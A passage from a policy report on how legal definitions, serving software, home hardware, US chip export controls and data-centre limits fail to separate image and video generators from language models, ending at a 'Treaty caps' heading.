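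Regulators could name the autoencoder in a definition, but developers can swap it with little effort. ByteDance started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator, and replaced its image autoencoder with one for video. At first the model produced only meaningless pictures. Lin and colleagues tracked its recovery with a standard score for how far a set of generated images differs from real ones, where lower is better:

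| State of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original image model | 12.8 |
| Just after the swap | 294.3 |
| After 200 training steps | 27.8 |
| After 1,600 training steps | 13.05 |

For comparison, the later training on images and video took 130,000 steps.

The two sides also measure error differently. A language model's loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is large when the correct next token got a low probability:

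$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Movie Gen predicts the direction from noise to video, as Z-Image does for pictures, and its loss is the squared distance between the predicted direction $u_\theta$ and the true one, leaving out a tiny constant:

$$L_{\text{video}} = \lVert u_\theta(x_t, t, \text{prompt}) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2.$$

The loss function is a small part of the code. After the software computes the loss, the remaining steps are the same for text and video. PyTorch or JAX works out how each parameter affected the error, the communication library adds up the results from thousands of chips, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters. These programs do the same arithmetic on arrays of numbers whether the numbers came from text or video. The same is true of kernels, the short programs that carry out one operation on the chip, and of the compilers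 that produce many of them. A faster kernel for two-way attention would help video models, as well as the several language models that now use two-way attention.

### Diffusion models that write text

*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced Google's June 2026 release of a language model that writes by diffusion, with weights anyone can download. Earlier diffusion language models include Google's Gemini Diffusion, Inception Labs' commercial model Mercury, and LLaDA, whose weights are also public. Google described the new model in detail and built it from Gemma 4, an ordinary language model, which makes diffusion easy to compare with the usual way of generating text.

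Text poses a problem that pictures don't. A slightly noisy pixel is still a colour, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "seven". DiffusionGemma therefore uses random tokens as its noise. In training, the software takes a block of 256 tokens, picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a random one with probability $t$. The network has to recover the original block. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), generation works like this:

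1. The model reads the prompt with a causal mask, exactly as Gemma 4 would, and stores the results in a key-value cache.
2. The software fills a block of 256 positions with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000.
3. The network processes the whole block with two-way attention and computes, for every position, a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
4. The software draws a token for each position but keeps only the ones the model is surest of. It measures the uncertainty at each position by its entropy, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. Starting with the most certain position, it accepts tokens until their entropies add up to about 0.1, and it fills the other positions with new random tokens.
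5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to 48 times. They stop early if the average entropy falls to 0.005 and the most likely text hasn't changed since the previous pass. On average this takes about 12 passes.
6. The model reads the finished block with a causal mask, adds it to the cache, and starts on the next block.

The limit in step 4 guards against mismatched words when the model writes several tokens at once. Suppose the model gives "San Francisco" and "New York" similar probabilities. The software draws both words in the same pass, and neither choice depends on the other, so the result might be "San York". If the software accepts only near-certain tokens, it usually settles one word first, and the next pass can choose the other to match. The model can also revise tokens within the block, which a model that writes from left to right can't do.

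DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per pass, compared with three to six for a conventional model using the best methods for guessing ahead. It generates roughly 1,500 tokens per second on one H100. Its output quality is somewhat lower than Gemma 4's.

For a legal definition, how Google made DiffusionGemma matters more than its speed. Google retrained the finished weights of Gemma 4 on less than a tenth of the tokens used in the original training. The loss is still that of a language model, a sum of the log-probabilities of the correct tokens, so the squared-distance loss goes with continuous data such as latents, not with diffusion in general. The retrained weights also still run in the original Gemma 4 code, which generates one token at a time, so whether they are a diffusion model depends on the program that runs them. When generating one token at a time, the model scores between DiffusionGemma's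 normal mode and Gemma 4.

### Image generators that work like language models

Some image models also use methods developed for language models. For Google's Parti, a small network first divides each picture into a grid and replaces each cell with the number of the closest match in a fixed list of visual patterns, so a grid of 32 by 32 cells becomes a series of 1,024 numbers. A transformer then learns to predict the next number from the caption and the previous numbers, with the same loss as a language model. The transformer runs 1,024 times to generate a picture, while Z-Image's base model runs about 100 times.

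With little change, this design allows one model to produce both text and images. A developer can put words and visual patterns in a single list, perhaps with 250,000 entries for words and the next 8,000 for patterns. The same network can then write a sentence, produce a marker that starts an image, continue with 1,024 patterns, and return to words. Alternatively, the developer can keep diffusion for the images. DiffusionGemma shows that one set of weights can work with both a causal mask and two-way attention, so a model could use the mask for text and two-way attention for image patches.

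Some companies no longer list image and language models separately. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index puts Imagen and Veo under "Generative models", but it puts newer generators such as Gemini 3 Pro Image with the Gemini language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image share one card, though this doesn't prove that they share weights. A regulator using the index to list Google's image models would have to look under both headings.

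### "Diffusion" and "transformer" as legal terms

In the Veo 3 card, Google calls latent diffusion "the de facto standard approach" for generating images, audio and video. A rule that named "diffusion" would therefore have covered most media generators and very few chatbots in 2025, which a legislator might consider good enough. The table shows how the two words would sort some of the models described so far.

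| Model | Output | How it generates | Rule for "diffusion models" | Rule for "transformers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Text | One token at a time | Misses it | Covers it |
| DiffusionGemma | Text | Blocks of 256 tokens, or one at a time | Covers it, at least in its normal mode | Covers it |
| Parti | Images | One piece at a time | Misses it | Covers it |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Images | Denoising, with a U-Net | Covers it | Probably misses it |
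| Movie Gen | Video | Flow matching | Open to dispute | Covers it |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Video with sound | Not stated on its card | Unclear | Covers it |

"Transformer" fails quickly. Nearly all the models in the table are transformers, and the exception is an old image generator whose successor is one.

"Diffusion" fails in less obvious ways. Movie Gen uses flow matching, the straight-line blend of noise and picture that Z-Image also uses. In *Movie Gen*, Meta contrasts this method with "the diffusion formulation" and reports that flow matching gave better results. Yu and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, treat flow matching as one way to train a diffusion model. A company's lawyers could credibly cite Meta's paper to argue that a law on diffusion models doesn't apply to their product, and a regulator could credibly cite the other two papers in reply.

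Developers also change methods for their own reasons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the company's newer video generator as "a transformer-based model" and doesn't mention diffusion. The generator may well use diffusion, but an official couldn't tell from the card alone. Like Veo 3, it produces video with sound, and a faked speech would do the same damage whichever method made it. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma* page describes Google's text model as "a block-diffusion language model", so a rule for diffusion models and a rule for language models would both cover it.

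A careful drafter could repair some of this by defining a diffusion model as one that starts from random values and refines them over repeated steps. That would settle the dispute over flow matching in the regulator's favour, but it would still cover DiffusionGemma. To exclude it, the drafter would have to limit the law to models that output images or video. That limit alone would separate Movie Gen from DiffusionGemma, so the only effect of also requiring diffusion would be to exempt image generators like Parti.

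## Shared serving systems, and image models on home computers

Image and language models long ran on separate serving software, so a rule could have covered the software for one without affecting the other. But since late 2025, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source servers for language models, have added image and video generation. Some image models also run on a home computer's graphics card, without a serving company.

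### Why the servers were separate

A server running a language model can't know in advance how much memory each key-value cache will need, because answers vary in length. vLLM therefore divides the chip's memory into small blocks and assigns more of them as a conversation gets longer. It also updates the batch between tokens, removing finished conversations and adding waiting ones.

Diffusion is more predictable because, as Kang and colleagues point out, the model, the picture size, the number of frames and the number of steps determine every operation beforehand, whatever the prompt. Their server, Xema, calculates how much memory each type of request needs before any user arrives, by running the model on placeholders that have the right shape but no content. Designers of diffusion servers therefore concentrate on other techniques, such as splitting a large picture among several chips or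 reusing results from one denoising step in the next.

Handling several requests at once also helps language models more than image models, because generating a single picture already keeps the chip busy. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026) found that the image generator Qwen-Image produced 0.41 small pictures per second on an H100 with one request at a time and 0.82 with eight, but each user waited four times as long. For a language model on an H200, going from one request to 32 raised the number of answers per second almost ninefold, and each user waited 3.6 times as long.

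Separate servers were awkward for models that combine both methods. GLM-Image, for example, uses a 9-billion-parameter language model to determine what the picture should contain and a 7-billion-parameter diffusion transformer to draw it. *vLLM-Omni* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers had to connect such parts with model-specific code and lost much of the speed that a good server provides.

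### One request through vLLM-Omni

vLLM (2025) announced vLLM-Omni as an extension that anyone who knew vLLM could use. It divides a model into stages and gives each stage its own engine, the program that does the computing. Language stages use the ordinary vLLM engine, and diffusion stages use a new one. An orchestrator keeps track of each request and sends it from stage to stage, while a connector moves the data.

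ByteDance's BAGEL, which can both discuss pictures and make them, shows how the parts work together. By default it has a language stage and a diffusion stage, according to vLLM's *BAGEL-7B-MoT*. A request for a picture goes like this:

1. The server receives the prompt in the format that OpenAI uses for its own services, cuts it into tokens, and passes it to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator records the request and sends it to a copy of the language stage.
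3. The language engine reads the prompt (the prefill phase) and stores the resulting keys and values in its cache.
4. The connector carries the cache to the diffusion stage, through shared memory if both stages are on one machine and over the network if they aren't. The orchestrator handles only a short note that says where to find the data.
5. The diffusion engine loads the cache as though it had read the prompt itself, and the patches of the picture draw on the prompt's keys and values at every denoising step.
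6. The server decodes the picture and returns it.

If the user asks a question instead, the language stage writes the answer and the diffusion stage isn't needed.

On one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, Yin and colleagues used vLLM-Omni to cut the time BAGEL took to generate a 1,024-pixel picture from 23.1 seconds with the model's original code to 9.6 seconds. The gain was much smaller for models that use only diffusion, which vLLM-Omni ran 1.26 times as fast as Diffusers, a popular open-source library for such models. Moving data between stages took very little time. In a speech model whose answers took tens of seconds, the main transfer took 5.5 milliseconds.

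Serving chat with the same software as image models slows it only slightly. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* compares a language model inside vLLM-Omni with the same model on plain vLLM, using one H200 and 32 simultaneous requests. Both finished an answer in 13.7 seconds on average, but the first word took 0.86 seconds to appear on vLLM-Omni and 0.56 seconds on plain vLLM. So a company has little technical reason to keep a separate system for chat.

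### What the two kinds of model share

Text and image requests share the orchestrator, the connector, the web interface and the hardware plug-ins. When vLLM-Omni starts, it detects the machine's chips and loads the matching plug-in. There are plug-ins for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei (Ascend) and the Chinese manufacturer Moore Threads. Support is broadest on Nvidia's chips, but the orchestrator works the same way on all five makers' chips.

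The language and diffusion engines remain separate because generating tokens and denoising images need different scheduling. But the diffusion engine uses vLLM's fast attention code, and for some models it now manages a key-value cache in blocks, as a language engine does.

SGLang can also generate images and video, using its existing scheduler and many of its kernels, as described in *SGLang Diffusion* (2025) by LMSYS, the organisation that develops it. In tests on H100s and H200s, SGLang was 1.2 to 5.9 times as fast as Diffusers. LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026) reports that SGLang ran a recent video model 1.85 to 1.95 times as fast as Diffusers for the same denoising work. Skipping part of that work raised this to as much as 6.2 times, but the videos then differed visibly from the originals. These are the developers' own tests, and Diffusers is fairly easy to outperform.

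Xema, the diffusion server that Kang and colleagues presented in July 2026, shows that specialised software can still be much better when memory is short. They sent eight requests per minute for FLUX.2 images to four Nvidia A6000s, workstation cards with 48 gigabytes each. Xema finished 66.6% of the requests on time and vLLM-Omni 18.2%, counting a request as on time if it took no more than 2.5 times the best achievable time for its type. Xema needed no special chips. It saved memory only when a request would otherwise have run out, whereas vLLM-Omni's methods slow down the whole request.

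### Restricting the server, the interface or the engine

If a government worried about chatbots required a licence to run vLLM-Omni or SGLang, the licence would also cover image generators, video generators and the robot controllers that vLLM-Omni supports. It would not cover chatbots run on other software, and an image company could avoid it by switching to Xema or Diffusers. A duty on the cloud company that hosts the server would be harder to avoid by changing software, but it would also apply to both language and image models unless the law required the host to treat them differently.

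The web interface looks like a better place to separate image generation from text generation, because the two usually have different addresses. NVIDIA's *Diffusion*, a guide to running SGLang under Nvidia's Dynamo software, lists one address for chat, another for images and a third for video. An operator could switch off the image address and leave chat running. But vLLM-Omni can also return pictures from some models through its chat address, so the operator would have to check what each model produces. The rule would then apply to outputs, and the address would only be a convenient place to enforce it.

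A ban on only the diffusion engine would be narrower. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* lists 24 image models, of which four combine a language stage with a diffusion stage and the other 20 run on the diffusion engine alone. The ban would therefore stop nearly all image generation in vLLM-Omni but leave ordinary chatbots running. It would also stop some speech generators, along with robot controllers such as Nvidia's GR00T, which use diffusion to choose movements.

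Banning the language engine instead would work less well. It would stop most chatbots, but it would also stop GLM-Image and the default version of BAGEL from making pictures. BAGEL could still answer questions, because its operator can choose a second set-up in which the diffusion engine runs the whole model, including the language part. By contrast, SGLang's language system can run a diffusion model. LMSYS's *Power Up Diffusion LLMs* (2025) explains how engineers added LLaDA 2.0, which writes text by diffusion, without changing the system's core design.

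Operators can also change what a model does by switching its configuration file. vLLM's *HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct* lists three such files for Tencent's image model. One loads both the language and diffusion stages so the model can make pictures, one loads only the language stage so it can write text, and one loads only the diffusion stage. An inspector would therefore need to know which file a company was using as well as which model it had installed.

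### The same models on a home graphics card

All of these rules assume someone runs a server for other people. *Z-Image* reports that Z-Image-Turbo, the fast version of Alibaba's image generator, fits on a consumer graphics card with less than 16 gigabytes of memory. Its denoising network takes 12.3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The text encoder, Qwen3-4B, would take another 8 gigabytes. But it runs only once per picture, so software can move it to the computer's main memory before denoising starts.

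Language models of a similar size fit on the same card. The table shows how much memory each model's parameters take up at two bytes each, the usual format, and at half a byte each, a compressed format that somewhat reduces quality.

| Model | Output | Parameters | Weights at two bytes | Weights at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, smallest version | Video | 1.3 billion | 2.6 GB | 0.7 GB |
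| Qwen3-4B | Text | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| Z-Image-Turbo, denoising network | Images | 6.15 billion | 12.3 GB | 3.1 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, language part | Text | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| LLaMA 2-13B | Text | 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| FLUX.2, denoising network | Images | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| LongCat-Flash-Omni, language part | Text | 560 billion | 1,120 GB | 280 GB |

The models also need working memory. With compressed weights and the cache for a long conversation, LLaMA 2-13B would use about 13 gigabytes and still fit. Anyone who runs Z-Image-Turbo at home needs a copy of Qwen3-4B to encode prompts, and that copy can also answer questions.

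Home cards are slower than data-centre chips, but one person doesn't need much speed. On a card with a tenth of an H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, Z-Image-Turbo's eight passes would take at least 4 seconds for a 1,024-pixel picture. The 7-billion-parameter language model could generate at most about 24 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read. Data centres need far more powerful chips mainly because they serve many people at once and run much larger models.

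The 16-gigabyte limit is not sharp either. Software can run a model that is too big for the card by keeping part of it in the computer's main memory and fetching that part when needed, though this is slower. Kang and colleagues fitted FLUX.2 onto a 48-gigabyte card by moving 16 of its 56 blocks of layers to main memory. Moving all 56 would have saved more memory on the card but raised the time per denoising step from 3.1 to 8.4 seconds.

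Home computers often run the same image-generation software as data centres. LMSYS's *SGLang-Diffusion* (2026) announced support for Z-Image-Turbo and for Nvidia's 4090 and 5090 gaming cards in the same release. It also offered a plug-in for ComfyUI, a program in which users build image generators by connecting boxes. SGLang's documentation now lists Apple's own chips too. A licensing requirement for server software would therefore apply to hobbyists as well as companies, but officials would have no practical way to find the hobbyists.

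A rule enforced through data centres or cloud hosts doesn't cover image and language models run on home computers. A host can refuse a customer, filter prompts or keep records, but someone who has downloaded Z-Image-Turbo can run it without sending prompts to a host. The authorities can't recall downloaded copies, which would still work if every data centre in the country were shut down.

The gap probably matters more for images than for text. In Alibaba's own evaluation, Z-Image matches or beats leading image generators, including much larger ones, and a blackmailer may need only one convincing fake photograph. For text, people often worry about abilities that only the largest models have, and a model the size of LongCat-Flash-Omni would fill eighteen 16-gigabyte cards even when compressed. Top-end video generation is also still beyond home computers. vLLM (2026) used eight of Nvidia's B300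 data-centre chips to make a ten-second MiniMax-H3 clip in 8.7 seconds.

Host-based rules thus separate models by size and number of users more than by what they produce. They could reach a large chatbot or a video service with a million customers, but they would miss a person making fake photographs at home or using a small language model on the same graphics card to write scam emails.

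## Export rules on chips and limits on data centres

A government that can't control how someone uses a graphics card at home can still act earlier, when a company sells the chip or connects a data centre to the power grid. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted chip sales through export controls aimed mainly at China. The controls don't mention images or text, but they describe chips by a few numerical specifications, each of which matters more for some kinds of work than for others.

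### How the export rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives practically the same result. When the number formats give different results, the highest is the chip's TPP.

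BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the density measure is meant to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that have the same combined power. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four, each piece would have a TPP of 3,956, but its density would still be 19.4.

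The first rule, of October 2022, restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more on a forerunner of TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. It had no density test. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which kept their full arithmetic speed but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. A single H800 could therefore generate an image as fast as an H100. The slower links only affected work spread over several chips, such as training and running very large models. Alibaba still trained its image generator Z-Image on H800s.

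The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later. In its summary of the changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that it dropped link speed, kept the 2022 performance threshold and added density. The new rule created two classes of chip, with thresholds that Export Compliance Daily reported:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
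|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip in any of these rows needs a licence for China unless an exception applies. BIS added the lower class because chips below the 2022 threshold were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It didn't ask what the trained model would produce.

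### Gaming cards

The 2023 rule is stricter for chips designed or marketed for data centres than for others. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes how BIS set apart the "most powerful data-center ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt from the control if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, it can qualify for a licence exception that only requires the exporter to notify BIS, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

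Whether a chip needs a licence under this rule can depend on how it is marketed. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory, does about 390 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 3,120. Its chip measures 379 square millimetres, so its density is 8.2. The same chip would belong to the most powerful class if Nvidia sold it for data centres, but as a gaming card it needs no licence. The faster RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, which is over the limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

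The exemption presumably exists because millions of people buy these cards to play games. But it also covers 16-gigabyte cards that can run both Z-Image-Turbo and a compressed LLaMA 2-13B, so it favours small models over large ones, whether they generate images or text. The rule exempts the hardware that someone faking photographs is likely to use, although BIS never claimed that the rule was meant to prevent forgery.

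### What the H20 could still do

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the 2023 thresholds. SemiAnalysis reported in November 2023 that it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H20 has about one-seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is 2.9, compared with thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

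The H20 can be faster or much slower than an H100, depending on the task. At its peak speed, it can do 37 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, compared with 295 for an H100. It therefore spends less time waiting for memory when generating a reply for one user, but its slow arithmetic limits its speed in a denoising step.

The table estimates the times for LLaMA 2-13B and Z-Image from the peak specifications. It leaves out the key-value cache.

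| Work | H100 | H20 | H20 time as a multiple of H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one token for one user | 7.8 ms | 6.5 ms | 0.8 |
| Writing one token for each of 128 users | 7.8 ms | 22.5 ms | 2.9 |
| Reading a 2,000-token prompt | 53 ms | 351 ms | 6.7 |
| One denoising pass for a 1,024-pixel image | 51 ms | 340 ms | 6.7 |
| Training Z-Image | 314,000 chip-hours (on H800s) | about 2.1 million chip-hours | 6.7 |

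Real chips run below their peak speeds, so the ratios are more reliable than the times. Z-Image-Turbo needs only eight denoising passes, which would take at least 0.4 seconds on an H100 and 2.7 seconds on an H20. Someone who wants one picture would hardly mind the difference, but a company that makes ten million pictures a day would need almost seven times as many H20s as H100s.

The second row matters because a busy chatbot serves many users at once. If their conversations are short, the H20 becomes slower than the H100 at about 45 users. But long conversations have larger caches, so far fewer users fit in a chip's memory. With 8,192-token conversations in LLaMA 2-13B, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most eight users, and an H20 with 96 gigabytes can hold ten. At those limits, the H100 could generate at most about 337 tokens per second in total, and the H20 about 430. The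 H20 is therefore 28% faster for this work, even though it has one-seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed.

With a cache a fifth of that size, as in many later models, about 52 users fit on an H20. Reading the weights and caches then takes about 24 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes about half as long, so memory reads would still limit the speed.

The factor of 6.7 is probably a little too high for large training runs, because chips in a cluster spend part of their time exchanging data and the H20 has the same fast links as the H100. But the slowdown is about the same for language and image models, because training both depends mainly on arithmetic.

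The limit on arithmetic thus achieved much of what BIS wanted by making each chip far less useful for training. It also slowed image generation just as much, which nobody had proposed, while chatbots replied about as fast as before or faster. This unintended effect is the closest the export rules came to treating images and text differently. The difference also depends on how a model generates its output. The text model DiffusionGemma would lose much of its speed advantage on an H20, whereas the image model Parti would often run well.

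### Memory enters the rules

*The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, an article on Mondaq, points out that the hardware controls focused on processors until December 2024. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an H100 or H20. The new control applied to memory sold separately, which Chinese companies needed for their own accelerators. It didn't stop Nvidia from selling H20s with the memory already inside.

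In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. By then, many language models wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answered, which made the H20's high memory bandwidth more valuable. The government let sales resume that summer.

A limit on memory alone would instead hinder language models more than video models. A Chinese company that could get only GDDR7, the memory in one of the chips that Miao and colleagues tested, could still build a fairly good chip for generating videos, but a poor one for generating a language model's replies.

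### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its final days in January 2025. "Diffusion" here refers to the spread of AI technology around the world, not to diffusion models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to every country. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while most other countries would have been able to import about 50,000 H100s each over three years, or more under special authorisations.

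The rule also restricted the export of model weights, which the earlier chip rules had not covered. The restriction applied to models with private weights that had been trained using at least $10^{26}$ operations. It applied equally to text and image models, but the threshold alone would have exempted most image generators. Even if Alibaba's chips had run at full speed throughout, training Z-Image would have taken about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly one-ninetieth of the threshold.

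Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the country tiers and the control on model weights among the parts that BIS removed. American export rules still regulate hardware but once again have no separate control on large models.

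### Terms for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD could sell its MI325X, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, at 4.8 terabytes per second. On arithmetic-heavy work, one H200 can do as much as nearly seven H20s, and language models also generate replies faster on it than on an H20.

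The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the terms into law in January. BIS now decides case by case on chips that meet both of these conditions:

- a TPP below 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

Pillsbury (2026) explains that the bandwidth figure is the total between the processor and DRAM, the chip's main memory. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS evidently set the limits just above it. Nvidia's fastest Blackwell chips, at 8,000 gigabytes per second, exceed the limits on bandwidth alone. The Rubin CPX, which Nvidia designed for video and long prompts, has slower memory, but its arithmetic speed puts it far over the TPP limit.

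Because the 2026 terms limit both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, a manufacturer can't make up for slow arithmetic with very fast memory, as Nvidia did with the H20, or the reverse. The terms therefore affect image and language models more evenly than the 2023 thresholds did. But the bandwidth limit counts only DRAM, so Groq's first chip, which has only on-chip memory, would pass, although Groq designed it for work that depends on bandwidth.

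The other conditions don't depend on the type of model either. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number the manufacturer has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero. The exporter must also show that Chinese sales won't delay American orders. An American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Since a Taiwanese factory makes the H200, Nvidia has to import the chips for testing before it can export them. The imported chips are subject to a 25% tariff on chips meant for foreign customers, which Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes.

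Every buyer pays that price, whether it generates images or runs a chatbot. An official who reviews applications case by case could favour one use over the other, because each application must describe how the buyer will control access for training and running models. But the rule doesn't require such a preference, and a buyer could switch uses after delivery.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because their data centres served Chinese customers. BIS ended most of this access with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

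The rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts doing this after the chips arrive, its operator needs the licence. The rule applies worldwide. It also separately requires a licence to export the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mainly for buyers without an American parent company.

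The threshold of 12 million TPP equals the combined score of 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. That is enough to train some image generators. Alibaba reported using 314,000 chip-hours for Z-Image, which would take 758 H100s about 17 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to train a similar model without triggering the rule, but not as much as Meta used for the video generator Movie Gen, which ran on up to 6,144 H100s at once. Dividing the work among several buildings would not avoid the rule, because the threshold also applies to separate sites operating as a single pool, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

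Like the 2023 rule, the threshold counts only arithmetic performance. So 758 H200s use up the same allowance as 758 H100s but can generate up to 43% more tokens per second. A company renting chips to run a chatbot would choose H200s, while one that generates pictures would gain little from them.

Unlike its predecessors, the 2026 rule has an exemption that depends on what the software does. The exemption covers computing for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese retailer that rented 1,000 H100s in Japan only to choose which shoes to show each customer would need no licence, though someone would have to report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption would not apply if the retailer used the same chips to generate pictures of people wearing the shoes or to run a chatbot that answered questions about the shoes.

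WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, it also excludes any system containing a model that can generate such content. That could be a problem for a retailer that uses a language model to read product descriptions before ranking them, even if customers never see the model's text.

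The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has thus shown that an export rule can distinguish between kinds of AI, at least on paper. It separated AI that ranks existing content from AI that generates new content, and it put image generators and chatbots together in the second group. This grouping fits the dangers BIS lists, which include weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. Language models seem more useful for the first two, but a video generator would be very useful for disinformation.

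The new rule's legal basis is less secure than that of the older controls. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no hardware or software. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the authority for every part of the rule. If a court agreed, neither the restriction nor its exemption would apply, and the controls would again depend mostly on who buys the chip.

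### Power connections and building permits

States and cities usually have no say over chip exports, but they can decide what gets built and how much electricity it draws. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. These approvals depend on how many megawatts a site will need and whether the power lines can supply them, not on what the computers do. A pause therefore affects new sites for image generation, chatbots and ordinary business computing alike, and there is no obvious way to exempt narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task).

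Power demand separates large projects from small ones. Texas's 2025 law on large electricity users applies from 75 megawatts. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that xAI's Colossus needed, that would supply about 50,000 chips. Movie Gen's 6,144 H100s would need only about 9 megawatts. A 75-megawatt limit would therefore cover the largest language-model clusters but not the training of a leading 2024 video generator. This would make it a poor threshold for anyone concerned mainly about fake videos, although a company serving video to hundreds of millions of people might well exceed it.

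A moratorium also leaves existing data centres running, so both kinds of model stay online, but it slows how fast companies can add capacity. As demand grows, a company that can't expand has to decide how to divide its chips among image generation, chat and training. It will probably favour whatever earns the most or seems most important to its future. A moratorium could therefore change the balance between images and text, but the company would decide which one gains.

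Moratorium bills restrict building permits instead of power connections. In February 2026, New York legislators introduced one that would stop permits for new data centres for at least three years. A bill that covers all data centres includes those that store medical records or process card payments. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on the data centres behind the AI boom. That wording could exempt ordinary computing, but legislators would need to define an AI data centre.

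A law limiting AI data centres could define them by their number of accelerators, since a building that mainly stores files needs few. The definition would also cover some scientific computing, such as a weather service that runs its forecasts on GPUs, unless the law exempted it by name. A chip count could not distinguish image generators from language models, because both use the same chips. Legislators could exempt buildings used only for image generation, but enforcement would then depend on the owner's word or on monitoring the workload. A permit is poorly suited to enforcing this condition, because authorities grant it before the building exists, and an operator can later switch from an image generator to a chatbot in an afternoon.

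### Treaty caps

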